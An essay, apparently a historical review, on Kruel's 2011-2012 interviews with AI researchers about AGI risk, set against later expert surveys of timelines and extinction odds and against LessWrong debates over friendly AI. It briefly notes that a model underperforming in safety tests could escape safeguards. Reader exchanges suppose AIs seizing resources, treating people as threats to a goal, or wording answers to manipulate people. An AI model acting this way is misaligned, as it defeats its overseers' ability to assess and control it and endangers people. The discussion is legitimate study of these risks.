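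A reader of the Schmidhuber interview reported being about 20 times as concerned about a risk that might kill everyone as about one that might kill a tenth of humanity. If climate change had a 10 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity and AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be the same. But if the loss of a tenth counts as 1 and the loss of everyone as 20, climate change scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and AI scores 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so AI would be twice as important to this reader. Someone who also cared about all the people who might live in the future would put AI much further ahead.

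In *Stan Franklin on risks from AI*, Franklin called the chance that badly made AI would wipe people out "tiny", but said the harm would be so great that the expected loss was very hard to estimate. Most of the others who gave low probabilities did not mention the scale of the harm.

Ranking the dangers also hides how one can make another worse. Kruel thought the top risk was that, long before anyone built an AGI, automated research tools would lead to discoveries in biology and nanotechnology that hostile people could use to cause havoc. Someone who shared his view could reasonably list this risk under AI, disease or terrorism.

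The 2023 statement that Legg signed listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, two of the dangers that respondents had most often ranked above AI. On the Undark podcast in 2024, the presenter Brooke Borel said that even five years earlier, some people working on AI would have scoffed at the idea that it was dangerous.

### Too much awareness or too little

Respondents also disagreed about whether people were aware enough of the risks. Nilsson, Plaisted and Legg thought awareness was too low. Finin thought it was about right, and Uther saw no problem with most people not worrying. Hayes, Bentley and Pape thought the danger was greatly exaggerated, and Pape blamed films and scientists who oversell their work.

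Littman's group sometimes used robots to demonstrate its learning programs. He said that after every demonstration someone asked whether this was the first step toward Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He found that the question ended any useful discussion of the research. Bundy had also encountered this worry in public and had often been recruited to debate Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had popularised it.

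Kruel had not said whose awareness he meant. Demski thought the public knew a great deal about the risks and very little about the benefits, and that the reverse had been true of researchers until recently. Littman was describing audiences and Legg was thinking of the mainstream research community, so both could be right. Audiences who have seen *Terminator* may ask about Skynet every time, but their questions need not lead any researcher to study how to specify a machine's goals.

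Legg also saw a danger in greater awareness. He wrote that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Loveland had a different risk in mind: he expected automation to leave more people permanently unemployed after each recession, and hoped that democracy would survive.

### What developers do now

Large AI companies have adopted an approach close to Nilsson's, in which precautions increase with a model's abilities. Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities, for example in biology and hacking. A model that reaches the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. Google DeepMind, the successor to the company Legg co-founded, published its first Frontier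 Safety Framework in May 2024. The company aimed to repeat its tests each time the effective computing power behind its models had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in refining them.

Neither framework requires a proof of friendliness. Much of the work starts once there is a model to test, as Demski and Legg expected, and the frameworks include the tests before release that Orseau had hoped for. The defined levels also give the companies a more exact basis for action than Nilsson's sense of how close AGI was. But applying the levels depends on tests that reveal what a model can do, so a model that performs worse in testing than in use could receive too few safeguards.

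## How the interviews compare with surveys of experts

The forecasting project AI Impacts counts Kruel's interviews among the expert surveys of the period and reports 2035 as their median year for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI. This is close to the 2031 median of the fourteen people who gave all three dates on LessWrong, but earlier than the medians of 2040 to 2050 in three more formal surveys between 2009 and 2013. Those surveys put similar questions to defined groups, so they help to show how unusual Kruel's respondents were.

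### Three surveys from 2009 to 2013

Goertzel helped run the earliest of the three surveys. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the answers of 21 people who attended the 2009 AGI conference in Washington. Respondents gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing the schoolwork of a third-grader (a child of about eight), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. Respondents agreed little on the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others.

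The surveyed experts also predicted dates assuming that AGI research received an extra $100 billion, though a typing error sometimes gave the figure as $1 billion. This assumption changed their dates by only a few years. That now looks like their worst judgement, because much of the progress since then has come from spending huge sums on computing power.

On 16 January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a machine intelligence conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where both men worked. Thirty-five people answered (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). The question about dates was almost the same as Kruel's earliest one. Philosophers, AI researchers and other academics gave similar answers. They also gave the IBM computer Watson a median 64.5 per cent chance of winning its *Jeopardy!* contest, which it won easily the following month.

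Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, took more care over whom they asked. In 2012 and 2013 they sent the same questions to four groups:

- people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki
- people at two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on AGI and one on its impacts
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
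- the 100 most-cited authors in AI

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey asked experts when there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", if science continued without major disruption. Because they counted everyone they contacted, they could report a response rate of 31 per cent (170 of 549 people). Like Kruel, they received refusals, including one from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

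| Group | People who answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews on LessWrong | 14 with all three dates | 2020 | 2031 | 2067 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
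| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups together | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

### Why the dates differ

Kruel's median is the earliest in the table, probably because eight of the fourteen people behind it worked on AGI. Müller and Bostrom found the same tendency on a smaller scale, with a median of 2040 for people at the AGI conferences and 2050 for the most-cited authors. Their combined median of 2040 mainly reflects the views of people with a special interest in AGI, because people from the AGI conferences made up 42 per cent of all replies and the most-cited authors only 17 per cent.

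Some people may also have taken part in both the surveys and the interviews. Wang, whom Kruel interviewed, presented his paper on motivation at the AGI conference in Oxford in December 2012, so he could also be one of the 72 survey respondents. Agreement between the two sources may therefore be partly due to the same people answering in both.

The wording of the questions could add to the gap. Half of Kruel's fourteen answered his question about science, mathematics, engineering and programming. A machine could be good at all of these without being able to nurse a patient or mend a roof, so such a machine should arrive before one that can do most human jobs. Müller and Bostrom also let people answer "never", which 28 of the 170 did when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90 per cent. Kruel's form had no such option, so the doubters who gave him no dates are missing from his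 median.

### Estimates of very bad outcomes

The gap is wider for disasters. Müller and Bostrom asked people to suppose that such a machine would exist one day, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The averages were:

- 24 per cent for "extremely good"
- 28 per cent for good on balance
- 17 per cent for more or less neutral
- 13 per cent for bad on balance
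- 18 per cent for "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe

Most of Kruel's respondents who gave a figure for extinction put it at about 1 per cent or less.

Kruel's wording should have pushed his figures up, since he asked about AI that someone had made badly or that nobody had proved safe. Other differences worked in the opposite direction. The survey's "existential catastrophe" can include a permanent loss of freedom that leaves people alive, and its "long-run" has no time limit, whereas Kruel's final question covered only 100 years. The survey also gave five options, so someone with no opinion might put 20 per cent on each, and the averages are not very far from that. Kruel's respondents started with a blank space, where a sceptic could write zero.

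The estimates also depended on who answered. People from the AGI conferences gave an "extremely bad" outcome an average probability of 24 per cent, compared with 8 per cent among the most-cited authors and 6 per cent among respondents from the Greek association. One of the Oxford conferences was about the impacts of AGI, so it attracted people who were worried about them.

The 8 per cent average comes from only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors, but because we know the response rate, we can calculate a lower limit for the whole group. If the other 71 had all answered zero, the average for all 100 would be 0.29 × 8, or about 2.3 per cent. We can't do this for Kruel's interviews because he never said how many people he wrote to.

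At the 2009 conference, participants estimated the chance of a "negative" outcome if an open-source project, the American military or a profit-seeking company built the first AGI to pass the Turing test. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a version of the study for general readers, reported that four of the 21 put the chance above 60 per cent whoever built it. Only four participants gave the same estimate for all three builders, so most thought, as Hibbard did, that the danger depends partly on who controls the machine. But a negative outcome can be much milder than extinction, so these figures cannot be compared directly with Kruel's or with Müller and Bostrom's.

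Many respondents to the 2011 Oxford survey thought very good and very bad outcomes were both quite likely, and outcomes in between less so. An average doesn't show this, because someone who expects either a very good or a very bad outcome, with equal probability, has the same average as someone who expects AI to make little difference.

### How far the forecasts deserved trust

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, from a larger collection that the Singularity Institute had commissioned. They had theoretical reasons to expect the predictions to be poor. Experts do best when they make the same kind of judgement many times and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who forecast human-level AI had never had that feedback, because human-level AI had not yet arrived.

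The predictions contradicted each other badly, but the most common one, among experts and non-experts alike, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Six of the fourteen dates that Kruel's interviewees gave for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI fall in that range, counting from 2012, and all six came from AGI researchers. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, that will not by itself show that these researchers had foresight, because people who always predict it in about twenty years will eventually be right.

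Armstrong and Sotala also claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which became a popular reason to ignore both. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this mistaken claim to an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public data did not sort people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes the evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, though it does not show that they are good forecasters.

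Experts have not always been too optimistic either. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a series of lectures in London, and most thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away, in 2022 or later. That was a better forecast than the one a LessWrong reader had imagined experts making in 1960.

According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, forecasts about AI are probably less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. It suggests that published dates may be too early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to appear in print. Kruel published every answer he had permission to publish, so his interviews were less affected by the bias in what gets printed, but he could do nothing about optimists being more likely to become experts.

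#### What a median hides

The same article quotes Wang's interview with Kruel to show that people who give dates may be talking about different things. Wang's date was for his own kind of AGI, which would work on human principles but not necessarily have human abilities. A survey would have recorded only "2030", and someone calculating a median would have treated it as a date for the same event as Korb's 2200.

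The interviews also contain reasons, which readers can check later. Demski based his dates on when computers would be powerful enough to simulate a brain, so if computers improve faster than he expected, readers know to move his dates earlier. Readers can't adjust a median of 170 unexplained dates in this way. Müller and Bostrom's figures are still the better evidence of how common an opinion was, at least among the people they contacted.

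### Larger surveys of machine-learning researchers

From 2016 AI Impacts ran much larger surveys of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most of them did not work on AGI, so the results are closer to the opinion of the whole field. The median estimate for when "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 50 per cent chance of existing was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022. In 2023, after language models had improved rapidly, the median fell to 2047. That survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of the people invited.

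These surveys also provide the best evidence of how much wording affects the answers. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Some participants instead answered a question about the "full automation of labour", when machines could meet that standard in every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 the medians were 2047 and 2116. This 69-year gap is more than five times the 13-year change between the last two surveys.

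The choice of people can matter almost as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes volunteer forecasters, most of whom claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence, on a definition almost identical to AI Impacts' own, by 2030, which is 17 years earlier than the conference authors' median. The forecasters answered a little later, when AI was better, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

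#### The five per cent figure

Estimates of the probability of extinction changed less than the dates. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 1,321 answers to one 2023 question, which asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. If four in five people had answered 5 per cent, the rest would have needed to average 61 per cent to produce that mean. The median therefore doesn't represent the views of those who saw almost no danger or those who thought disaster more likely than not.

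In the 2026 study, people attending a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk answered a similar question. Their median answer before the event began was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording was slightly different, AI had advanced in the meantime, and people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be more worried than average.

*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reported the objection that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Christiano had a related worry, that Kruel's questions would put researchers off. Asking for a number may well make people treat a remote possibility as a serious one. But AI Impacts also let people spread their probability over outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for the worst was still 5 per cent. Leading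 questions are therefore unlikely to fully explain the risk estimates.

A larger sample would not settle the matter, because large surveys can also have low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly because they thought earlier surveys of predictions had hidden how varied researchers' opinions were. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, their sample was 53 per cent larger than that of the 2023 survey, but only 4 per cent of the people they contacted replied. That is at the bottom of the range of guesses for Kruel's response rate.

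### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The most recent large set of dates comes from a panel that includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Panel members explain their answers, as Kruel's interviewees did. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of reasoning in total.

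The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports new dates for AGI that the panel gave in April and May 2026. The institute's high standard for AGI requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

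The year 2050 is not quite comparable with the earlier medians, because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who held these median views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050 and a 60 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.75) by 2065. The chance would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s. This is later than the date Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave in 2012 and 2013, even though AI has advanced greatly since then. Part of the reason is that the earlier respondents had to consider only a machine as good as a typical worker.

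The panel may also be too cautious. In the same survey, experts predicted METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, using the 80 per cent success threshold instead of 50. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Underestimating progress on one measure does not prove that the experts are wrong about AGI, but it is a reason to suspect that their later dates are also too late.

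#### Has the disagreement narrowed?

Expert opinion has shifted on some questions. In 2025 and 2026, panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040, compared with past technologies. Among those who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent. But in the panel's first report, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of all the variation in their forecasts.

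Predicted dates still depend heavily on who gives them. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk research gave a median of 2033 for a 50 per cent chance of AGI. That is well before the panel's date of 2050, given two months later, and close to the dates AGI researchers gave Kruel in 2012.

Experts disagree even more about extinction. People at the February meeting gave a median 25 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. In an earlier forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The meeting's question was broader because it also covered disempowerment and causes other than AI, but this can hardly explain the more than sixtyfold gap between the meeting's estimate and the superforecasters'.

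The format in which people state a probability can greatly change their answer. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when it asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for a "1 in X" chance. Kruel's respondents chose their own format, so some of the range in their answers may reflect how they wrote small numbers as much as what they believed.

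Opinions about what to do seem to have changed more than the median estimate of the risk of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2012, Wang rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to slow down, and Hibbard thought it impossible. Researchers can agree about policy without agreeing on the risk of extinction, since one who puts it at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can both want to slow down.

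## Where the two sides talked past each other

Kruel's respondents and Muehlhauser's dialogue partners sometimes rejected claims that nobody had made, and LessWrong readers often did the same when responding to them. Clearer definitions would have ended some of these disputes, but in others the two sides would still have disagreed.

### Hayes and the word "friendly"

When Kruel asked about making AI "provably friendly", Hayes took "friendly" in its everyday sense. He saw no reason to expect a manufactured system to have any emotional stance towards people. He also thought it would not want power unless someone built it to, and as far as he knew nobody was doing that. He compared a superintelligent question-answering system to an "unworldly boffin", a scholar who answers whatever people ask but otherwise wants only to be left alone to think, and has no wish to change the world. He saw no inherent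 danger in such a device.

This described exactly what many LessWrong readers feared. An AI can be unfriendly in the institute's sense without disliking anyone. One reader wrote that a machine with no feelings about humans "should be terrifying". Another was amazed that Hayes thought a wish to be left alone to think could do no harm, since an agent with more resources can do more thinking. A boffin who does not know an answer looks for it. One reader argued that a general intelligence that cared only about answering questions would start making more of itself as soon as someone asked it a hard one, unless it was completely cut off from the world.

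The word explains only part of this. Kruel had defined the phrase for Hayes by putting "non-dangerous" in brackets after it, and Hayes denied the danger as well as the emotions. A better definition would have removed only his point about emotions.

The two sides still disagreed about whether a machine that answers questions has to want anything. A reader who defended Hayes pointed out that talk of software "wanting" things is a metaphor. Someone might build a far better version of Watson that answered questions intelligently and had no tendency to modify itself or the world. It could even work on questions in the background and share its answers once a day. Similarly, an ordinary calculator asked for ten trillion digits of pi runs until its memory is full and then stops. Hayes's critics had in mind a machine that chooses its actions according to whether they bring the answer closer, and that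 machine would try to get more memory. Hayes's kind seems sufficient for a question about grammar, but a question about how to cure a disease may require new experiments, and a machine that plans and runs experiments is already acting on the world.

Other readers thought that the machine could be dangerous without leaving its box. Someone could ask it how to build nanotechnology. If asked who would commit a crime the next day, it might word its answer so that people let the crime happen and the prediction came true. The defender replied that a machine only as good as a human expert was probably no more dangerous than one. Another reader answered that experts are dangerous, and would be much more so if they were easy to copy and had no scruples.

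#### The street lamp

One reader agreed with Hayes that AIs should have narrow, bounded goals. Another objected that a machine told to keep a street corner at a constant level of light might dislike the sun rising and setting. The first reader replied that any engineer would specify a broad band of acceptable levels instead, and that a street lamp with that goal would have no reason to act against the sun. A third reader responded, "You (would) have just sentenced humanity to extinction", arguing that the lamp's controller would treat people as a threat because they might one day remove the lamp, and would treat the rest of the universe as a source of energy for lighting.

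The engineer answered that the controller's utility would be *F* − *G*, where *F* depends on the light at the detectors and *G* on the resources used. *F* would be constant across the acceptable range of light levels and would count only the next five years, while *G* would rise ever more steeply as resource use increased. If perfect lighting for five years is worth 100 and the expected value of *F* is already 99, no plan can raise *F* by more than 1. The controller will therefore reject any plan that raises *G* by more than 1, and seizing a power station would raise it far more.

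A critic suggested that the controller could make money on the stock market and buy its own generators, so that its thinking cost nothing, or build a copy of itself without the resource meter. The engineer replied that *G* would count everything the machine directed towards lighting, including money it had earned. The critic found this plausible, provided that *G* also covered copies that hid what they were doing. The engineer admitted that it is hard to define such resources in terms a machine can use, but thought that a machine able to make these plans must already understand the idea. That argument repeats a mistake Hibbard made. Even if the controller understands the idea, someone still has to put it into *G*.

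This exchange made more progress than the one about Hayes because the participants wrote the goal down. By the end, the critic had largely accepted the design and thought such an accounting of resources would probably be possible. The remaining question was how to specify *G*, which is a technical problem that people can work on.

### Possible minds and the machines people will build

In their debate on Bostrom's paper, Muehlhauser defended the orthogonality thesis, a claim about which goals a machine could have, and Goertzel replied with a claim about which goals real machines would probably have. One reader of the dialogue asked Muehlhauser to stop citing the thesis, since perhaps no AI researcher denied it and anyone could avoid it by talking about what was likely in practice. Another reader thought the thesis gave the institute something extra to prove for no benefit. This reader thought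 it was enough to say that nobody, including Goertzel, knew which goals go with great intelligence, because anyone who thought that intelligence favoured good goals would then have to argue for it. A third reader did so, arguing that evolution tends to produce cooperative systems.

Readers also made the reverse mistake, taking Goertzel's claims about likely machines as claims about all possible ones. A commenter on the first part of the Muehlhauser and Goertzel dialogue accused him of believing that "any intelligence" would avoid certain goals. A reader of the second part protested that Goertzel expected a good upbringing to make an arbitrary, nonhuman agent friendly. Someone answered, "Non arbitrary but human-like", which correctly described Goertzel's plan.

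Definitions would have settled most of this, because almost any goal can be possible while builders choose from only a few. They would not have settled how often builders who aim at a good goal will miss it. Kaj Sotala, who did paid work for the institute, took up that question in *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012). He accepted Goertzel's complaint about random minds. He then argued that even the kind of machine Goertzel wanted to build and bring up would have "a very large chance" of being unfriendly. In substance, his argument runs:

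1. People will eventually lose control of the AGI's goals and behaviour.
2. The AGI may come to understand what people wanted, but this helps only if the understanding guides its actions in the right way.
3. To achieve that, the designers must define their intentions and all the concepts those intentions contain.
4. Everyday concepts have no fully satisfactory definitions, and a machine without human habits of learning would probably learn them slightly wrong.
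5. Nobody could check, because the AGI's concepts would be too hard to read.
6. The AGI may exploit any difference between its concepts and human ones, probably with catastrophic results.

Sotala's argument is much closer to what Goertzel had asked for than anything Salamon told him in 2010, and "very large" is more modest than "almost certain". Its last step is the weakest. Sotala thought that an AGI might destroy humanity merely because it had a different concept of time, but he did not show that small differences usually have such large effects. People also differ in what they mean by "fair" or "healthy" and mostly live together anyway, though none has a superhuman machine's power to act on the difference. One commenter thought Goertzel would reject the argument at this step because he did not believe human values were so complex and fragile. Goertzel had offered "Growth, Choice, and Joy"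 as a sufficient set of values for a friendly machine.

A reader with a background in theoretical computer science complained that Sotala had put numbers on informal ideas without defining an AGI. Another commenter disputed the older argument about random minds, pointing out that nearly all random programs crash and most of the others repeat a simple loop. A machine that works and can improve itself is therefore not typical of the space of programs. The commenter also argued that the simplest self-improving machines might avoid harming themselves by following a rule so broad that it protected all life, and called this "Greenpeace by default". The commenter admitted this was baseless speculation, but thought the same of the institute's claim that unfriendliness was the default.

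### A program with a goal or a person who grows up

A commenter on the Goertzel debate thought much of the disagreement arose because LessWrong regulars automatically thought of an AGI as a computer program, while people like Goertzel thought of at least some AGIs as partly like persons. The commenter imagined a scale from AIXI to a computer copy of a human brain. Goertzel wanted to build something in between, and the institute's supporters wanted something even more formal than AIXI. The commenter advised each side to begin with the kind of machine the other had in mind.

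In the Mickey Mouse argument, Muehlhauser asked whether a machine would change its utility function, which assumes that it has one and that everything else in the machine serves it. Another reader interpreted Goertzel as seeing the human mind as a collection of modules. Someone who combines modules for vision, language, mathematics and social life does not expect the result to venerate Mickey Mouse shapes. Such a mind may have no single utility function to keep or change, so Muehlhauser's question has no clear answer.

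Kruel deliberately played the critic in his comments on Sotala's draft. He asked why a superhuman machine whose utility function was the sentence "Make people happy" would not work out what people meant by it. He was picturing a machine that reads its goal as an intelligent employee reads an instruction. Sotala replied that an AGI does not interpret its programming, because it is its programming. He argued that people do not ask what purpose hunger evolved to serve and then stop being hungry if food would not serve it. He also said that if he discovered he was a robot whose maker had wanted him to have other values, he would not adopt them. He thanked Kruel for the objection, which had shown him that the draft needed this explanation.

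A better definition of "goal" would have helped here, because the word can mean either an instruction that a machine reads or whatever actually drives its behaviour. Once the two meanings are separate, Kruel's question becomes whether builders can make a machine that is driven to do what people mean. That is a disagreement of substance, which a definition could not have settled.

Readers had similar trouble with Wang's word "adaptive". One complained that he never distinguished means from ends, then added on 23 April that Wang seemed to do something like that after all. Another reconstructed an argument that Wang had not quite stated. According to this argument, nobody can build a mind that is intelligent from the start, so people will have to teach it. But they know how to teach only minds with roughly human instincts, so a mind without them would never become intelligent. If this were true,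 it would apply to the cold optimiser in the institute's examples. Language models now count against this empirical claim, because companies have trained them to do difficult intellectual work without giving them anything much like a child's instincts.

### Who has to prove what

Goertzel ended his debate with Muehlhauser by saying that an intuition is enough to start a project but not enough to stop someone else's. Others had been blunter than Muehlhauser about Goertzel's work. One LessWrong reader quoted a line about Goertzel's company as an example of the publicity Yudkowsky gave his rivals: "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die."

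The argument about proof continued in the comments. One critic insisted that the burden of proof lay entirely with the institute, and challenged it to describe something dangerous with a stated number of sensors, actuators and operations per second. Another reader replied with the title of a LessWrong essay, which holds that people are entitled to arguments but not to one particular proof. A reader defending Wang compared the institute to someone screaming at Dmitri Ivanovsky, the pioneer of virus research, in 1892 that he must not study viruses until he knew it was safe. Muehlhauser's own example had been the bird flu virus of 2012. The two examples support opposite conclusions because scientists knew so much more about viruses by 2012.

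Some of the confusion was about what would count as a proof. In the IEET essay, Goertzel noted that people who spoke of "provably non-dangerous" AGI rarely said what "provably" meant. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong reply to the same essay, asked the institute or its supporters to state the probabilities they had assigned, how they had arrived at them, and the decision procedure that had made friendly AI their first priority.

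Such numbers would have been useful, but people who agreed on them could still disagree about what to do. Let *p* be the chance that a project ends in catastrophe and *D* the harm if it does. Let *C* be what people lose if they stop a project that would have been safe. Going ahead has an expected cost of *pD*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is therefore better when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*).

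Goertzel had promised to stop if someone showed that his work would "most probably" be destructive, which means a probability above 50 per cent. That threshold is right only if losing the benefits of AGI is as bad as losing humanity. If losing humanity is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The two sides needed to compare these losses, but they argued about who had the burden of proof instead.

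The roles could also be reversed. A reader of Wang's debate imagined that Goertzel was a month from launching an AI that was 80 per cent Friendly, while Yudkowsky had a 95 per cent Friendly design ready and could raise it to 97 per cent in a month. If these figures are chances of a good outcome, and the first AI launched determines that outcome, Yudkowsky should launch at once. He would then be launching an AI without proof of safety, and taking a one in twenty risk with everyone's lives because waiting would be riskier.

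### Who counted as an expert

LessWrong readers did not worry much about Hayes's opinion. One argued that narrow AI and general AI were different fields with misleadingly similar names, and that experts tend to overestimate how far their knowledge extends. The same reader would have found the answers "far, far scarier" if Hayes had been a respected researcher in general AI.

Hayes read the comments and replied in an email that Kruel posted. As far as he could tell, general AI had achieved nothing yet and depended on a false view of what AI researchers do. He strongly suspected the field existed only because most experts in actual AI did not believe the "more hysterical" predictions of disaster.

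He was right that the field had achieved little by 2012, but wrong about why it existed, since Goertzel and Wang worked in it and also rejected those predictions. The readers' sharp distinction between the fields has also held up poorly, because language models grew out of ordinary machine-learning research, much of which those readers would have called narrow.

Another reader asked what important things Kruel's respondents had discovered, and recalled that most leading physicists dismissed the atomic bomb in 1930, including Ernest Rutherford, who had at least split the atom. The example weakens the reader's point, because it shows that someone who makes a great discovery can still be wrong about its consequences. Someone else replied more sensibly that Hayes's view was very common and deserved a proper answer whatever he had invented.

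Readers disagreed about whether his confidence was good or bad news. One said that it should make people more hopeful about the next century. Another said that it should make them less hopeful, because researchers who deny a danger will not prevent it. A third objected that nobody can become gloomier both when experts see a danger and when they do not. This is correct, but the second reader's position was consistent, because he or she had also said that worried answers would have been encouraging. If that reader gives humanity an 80 per cent chance and thinks an expert is equally likely to be calm or worried, and a calm answer lowers the figure to 75 per cent, then a worried one must raise it to 85.

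In the comments on *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a LessWrong post of 10 May 2012 about the Goertzel debate, one critic also attacked the institute's own expertise. The critic said that its people were good communicators who lacked technical competence, and doubted that they had degrees. Another commenter counted eleven researchers and associates and found only one without a degree. The critic objected that most of the associates might not share the institute's views. Degrees would not have settled much, since by 2012 nobody had built an AGI or made one safe. A reader of Wang's debate asked whether even AGI researchers were experts on AI safety.

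### How readers judged the debates

One reader of the Wang debate complained about jargon in the paragraph where Muehlhauser reported that Yudkowsky once "proclaimed" that people should do the impossible. A second reader disliked the same words. A third did not mind the ideas but saw no reason to send a professor of AI to blog posts about them. Another suggested naming two or three essential articles at the start, as Wang had done with his own papers, saying that nobody reads five links in an email.

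One reader, who claimed no special knowledge, found Wang far more convincing because his points were clear, while Muehlhauser kept referring to papers that Wang did not respect. The reader praised Wang for saying that even controlling an AGI's experience cannot guarantee safety, and that people are unlikely to make an AGI safe without knowing how to build one. Muehlhauser replied that he agreed with both statements, and wished that Wang had read the articles he kept linking to.

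Other readers distrusted how easily Wang persuaded people. One thought his talk of education and babies appealed to the habit of treating machines as human. Another had at first preferred Wang too, but then decided this was because Wang was a professor and had written as if to someone who had read a couple of books on the subject. But clarity is a poor reason to suspect an argument, and Muehlhauser could also have explained his own in plain words.

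Some regulars thought less of AI researchers afterward. One commenter, who referred to the institute as "we", was instead dismayed that Wang thought so little of its arguments, and concluded that it had to communicate better. Another had asked two researchers for their reactions and reported that they considered Bostrom a "sloppy thinker" and the institute naive about AGI. A third proposed approaching students, because they would lose less by deciding that AI research was dangerous.

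The tone of readers' comments also did harm. After Kruel passed on one respondent's complaint that readers "think I'm an idiot", a reader asked the others not to post criticism that only repeated a standard LessWrong argument. Nilsson, who thought the site's goals were extremely important, had told Kruel that blogs like LessWrong mainly attract people who already agree with them.

#### Translators and bystanders

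Some readers thought the two sides needed help understanding each other. One, who had cringed at the Goertzel debate, planned to offer to help Muehlhauser understand Goertzel. In the comments on *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a reader blamed Muehlhauser's failure to understand Goertzel for the popular belief that Goertzel expected every AGI to be friendly. Another advised that when one speaker is discussing the kind of AI people are likely to build, the other should do the same and leave AI "in general" for later. A sceptic replied that the institute communicated well enough but its ideas were bad.

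Someone explaining each side's position to the other could have corrected the mistake about arbitrary minds in a sentence, but could not have settled how fragile human values are. More time to debate would not have helped on its own either. One commenter recalled that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated the intelligence explosion at unreasonable length and both kept their intuitions more or less intact.

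The post started from Goertzel's remark that both sides had stronger intuitions than arguments. It suggested that bystanders judge how reliable each side's intuitions were and combine the two positions accordingly. Bystanders could ask what had produced an intuition, how many people shared it, and how often its holder had been right before. The participants could help by supplying this information, and could base their own important decisions on the combined position, as if they were bystanders too.

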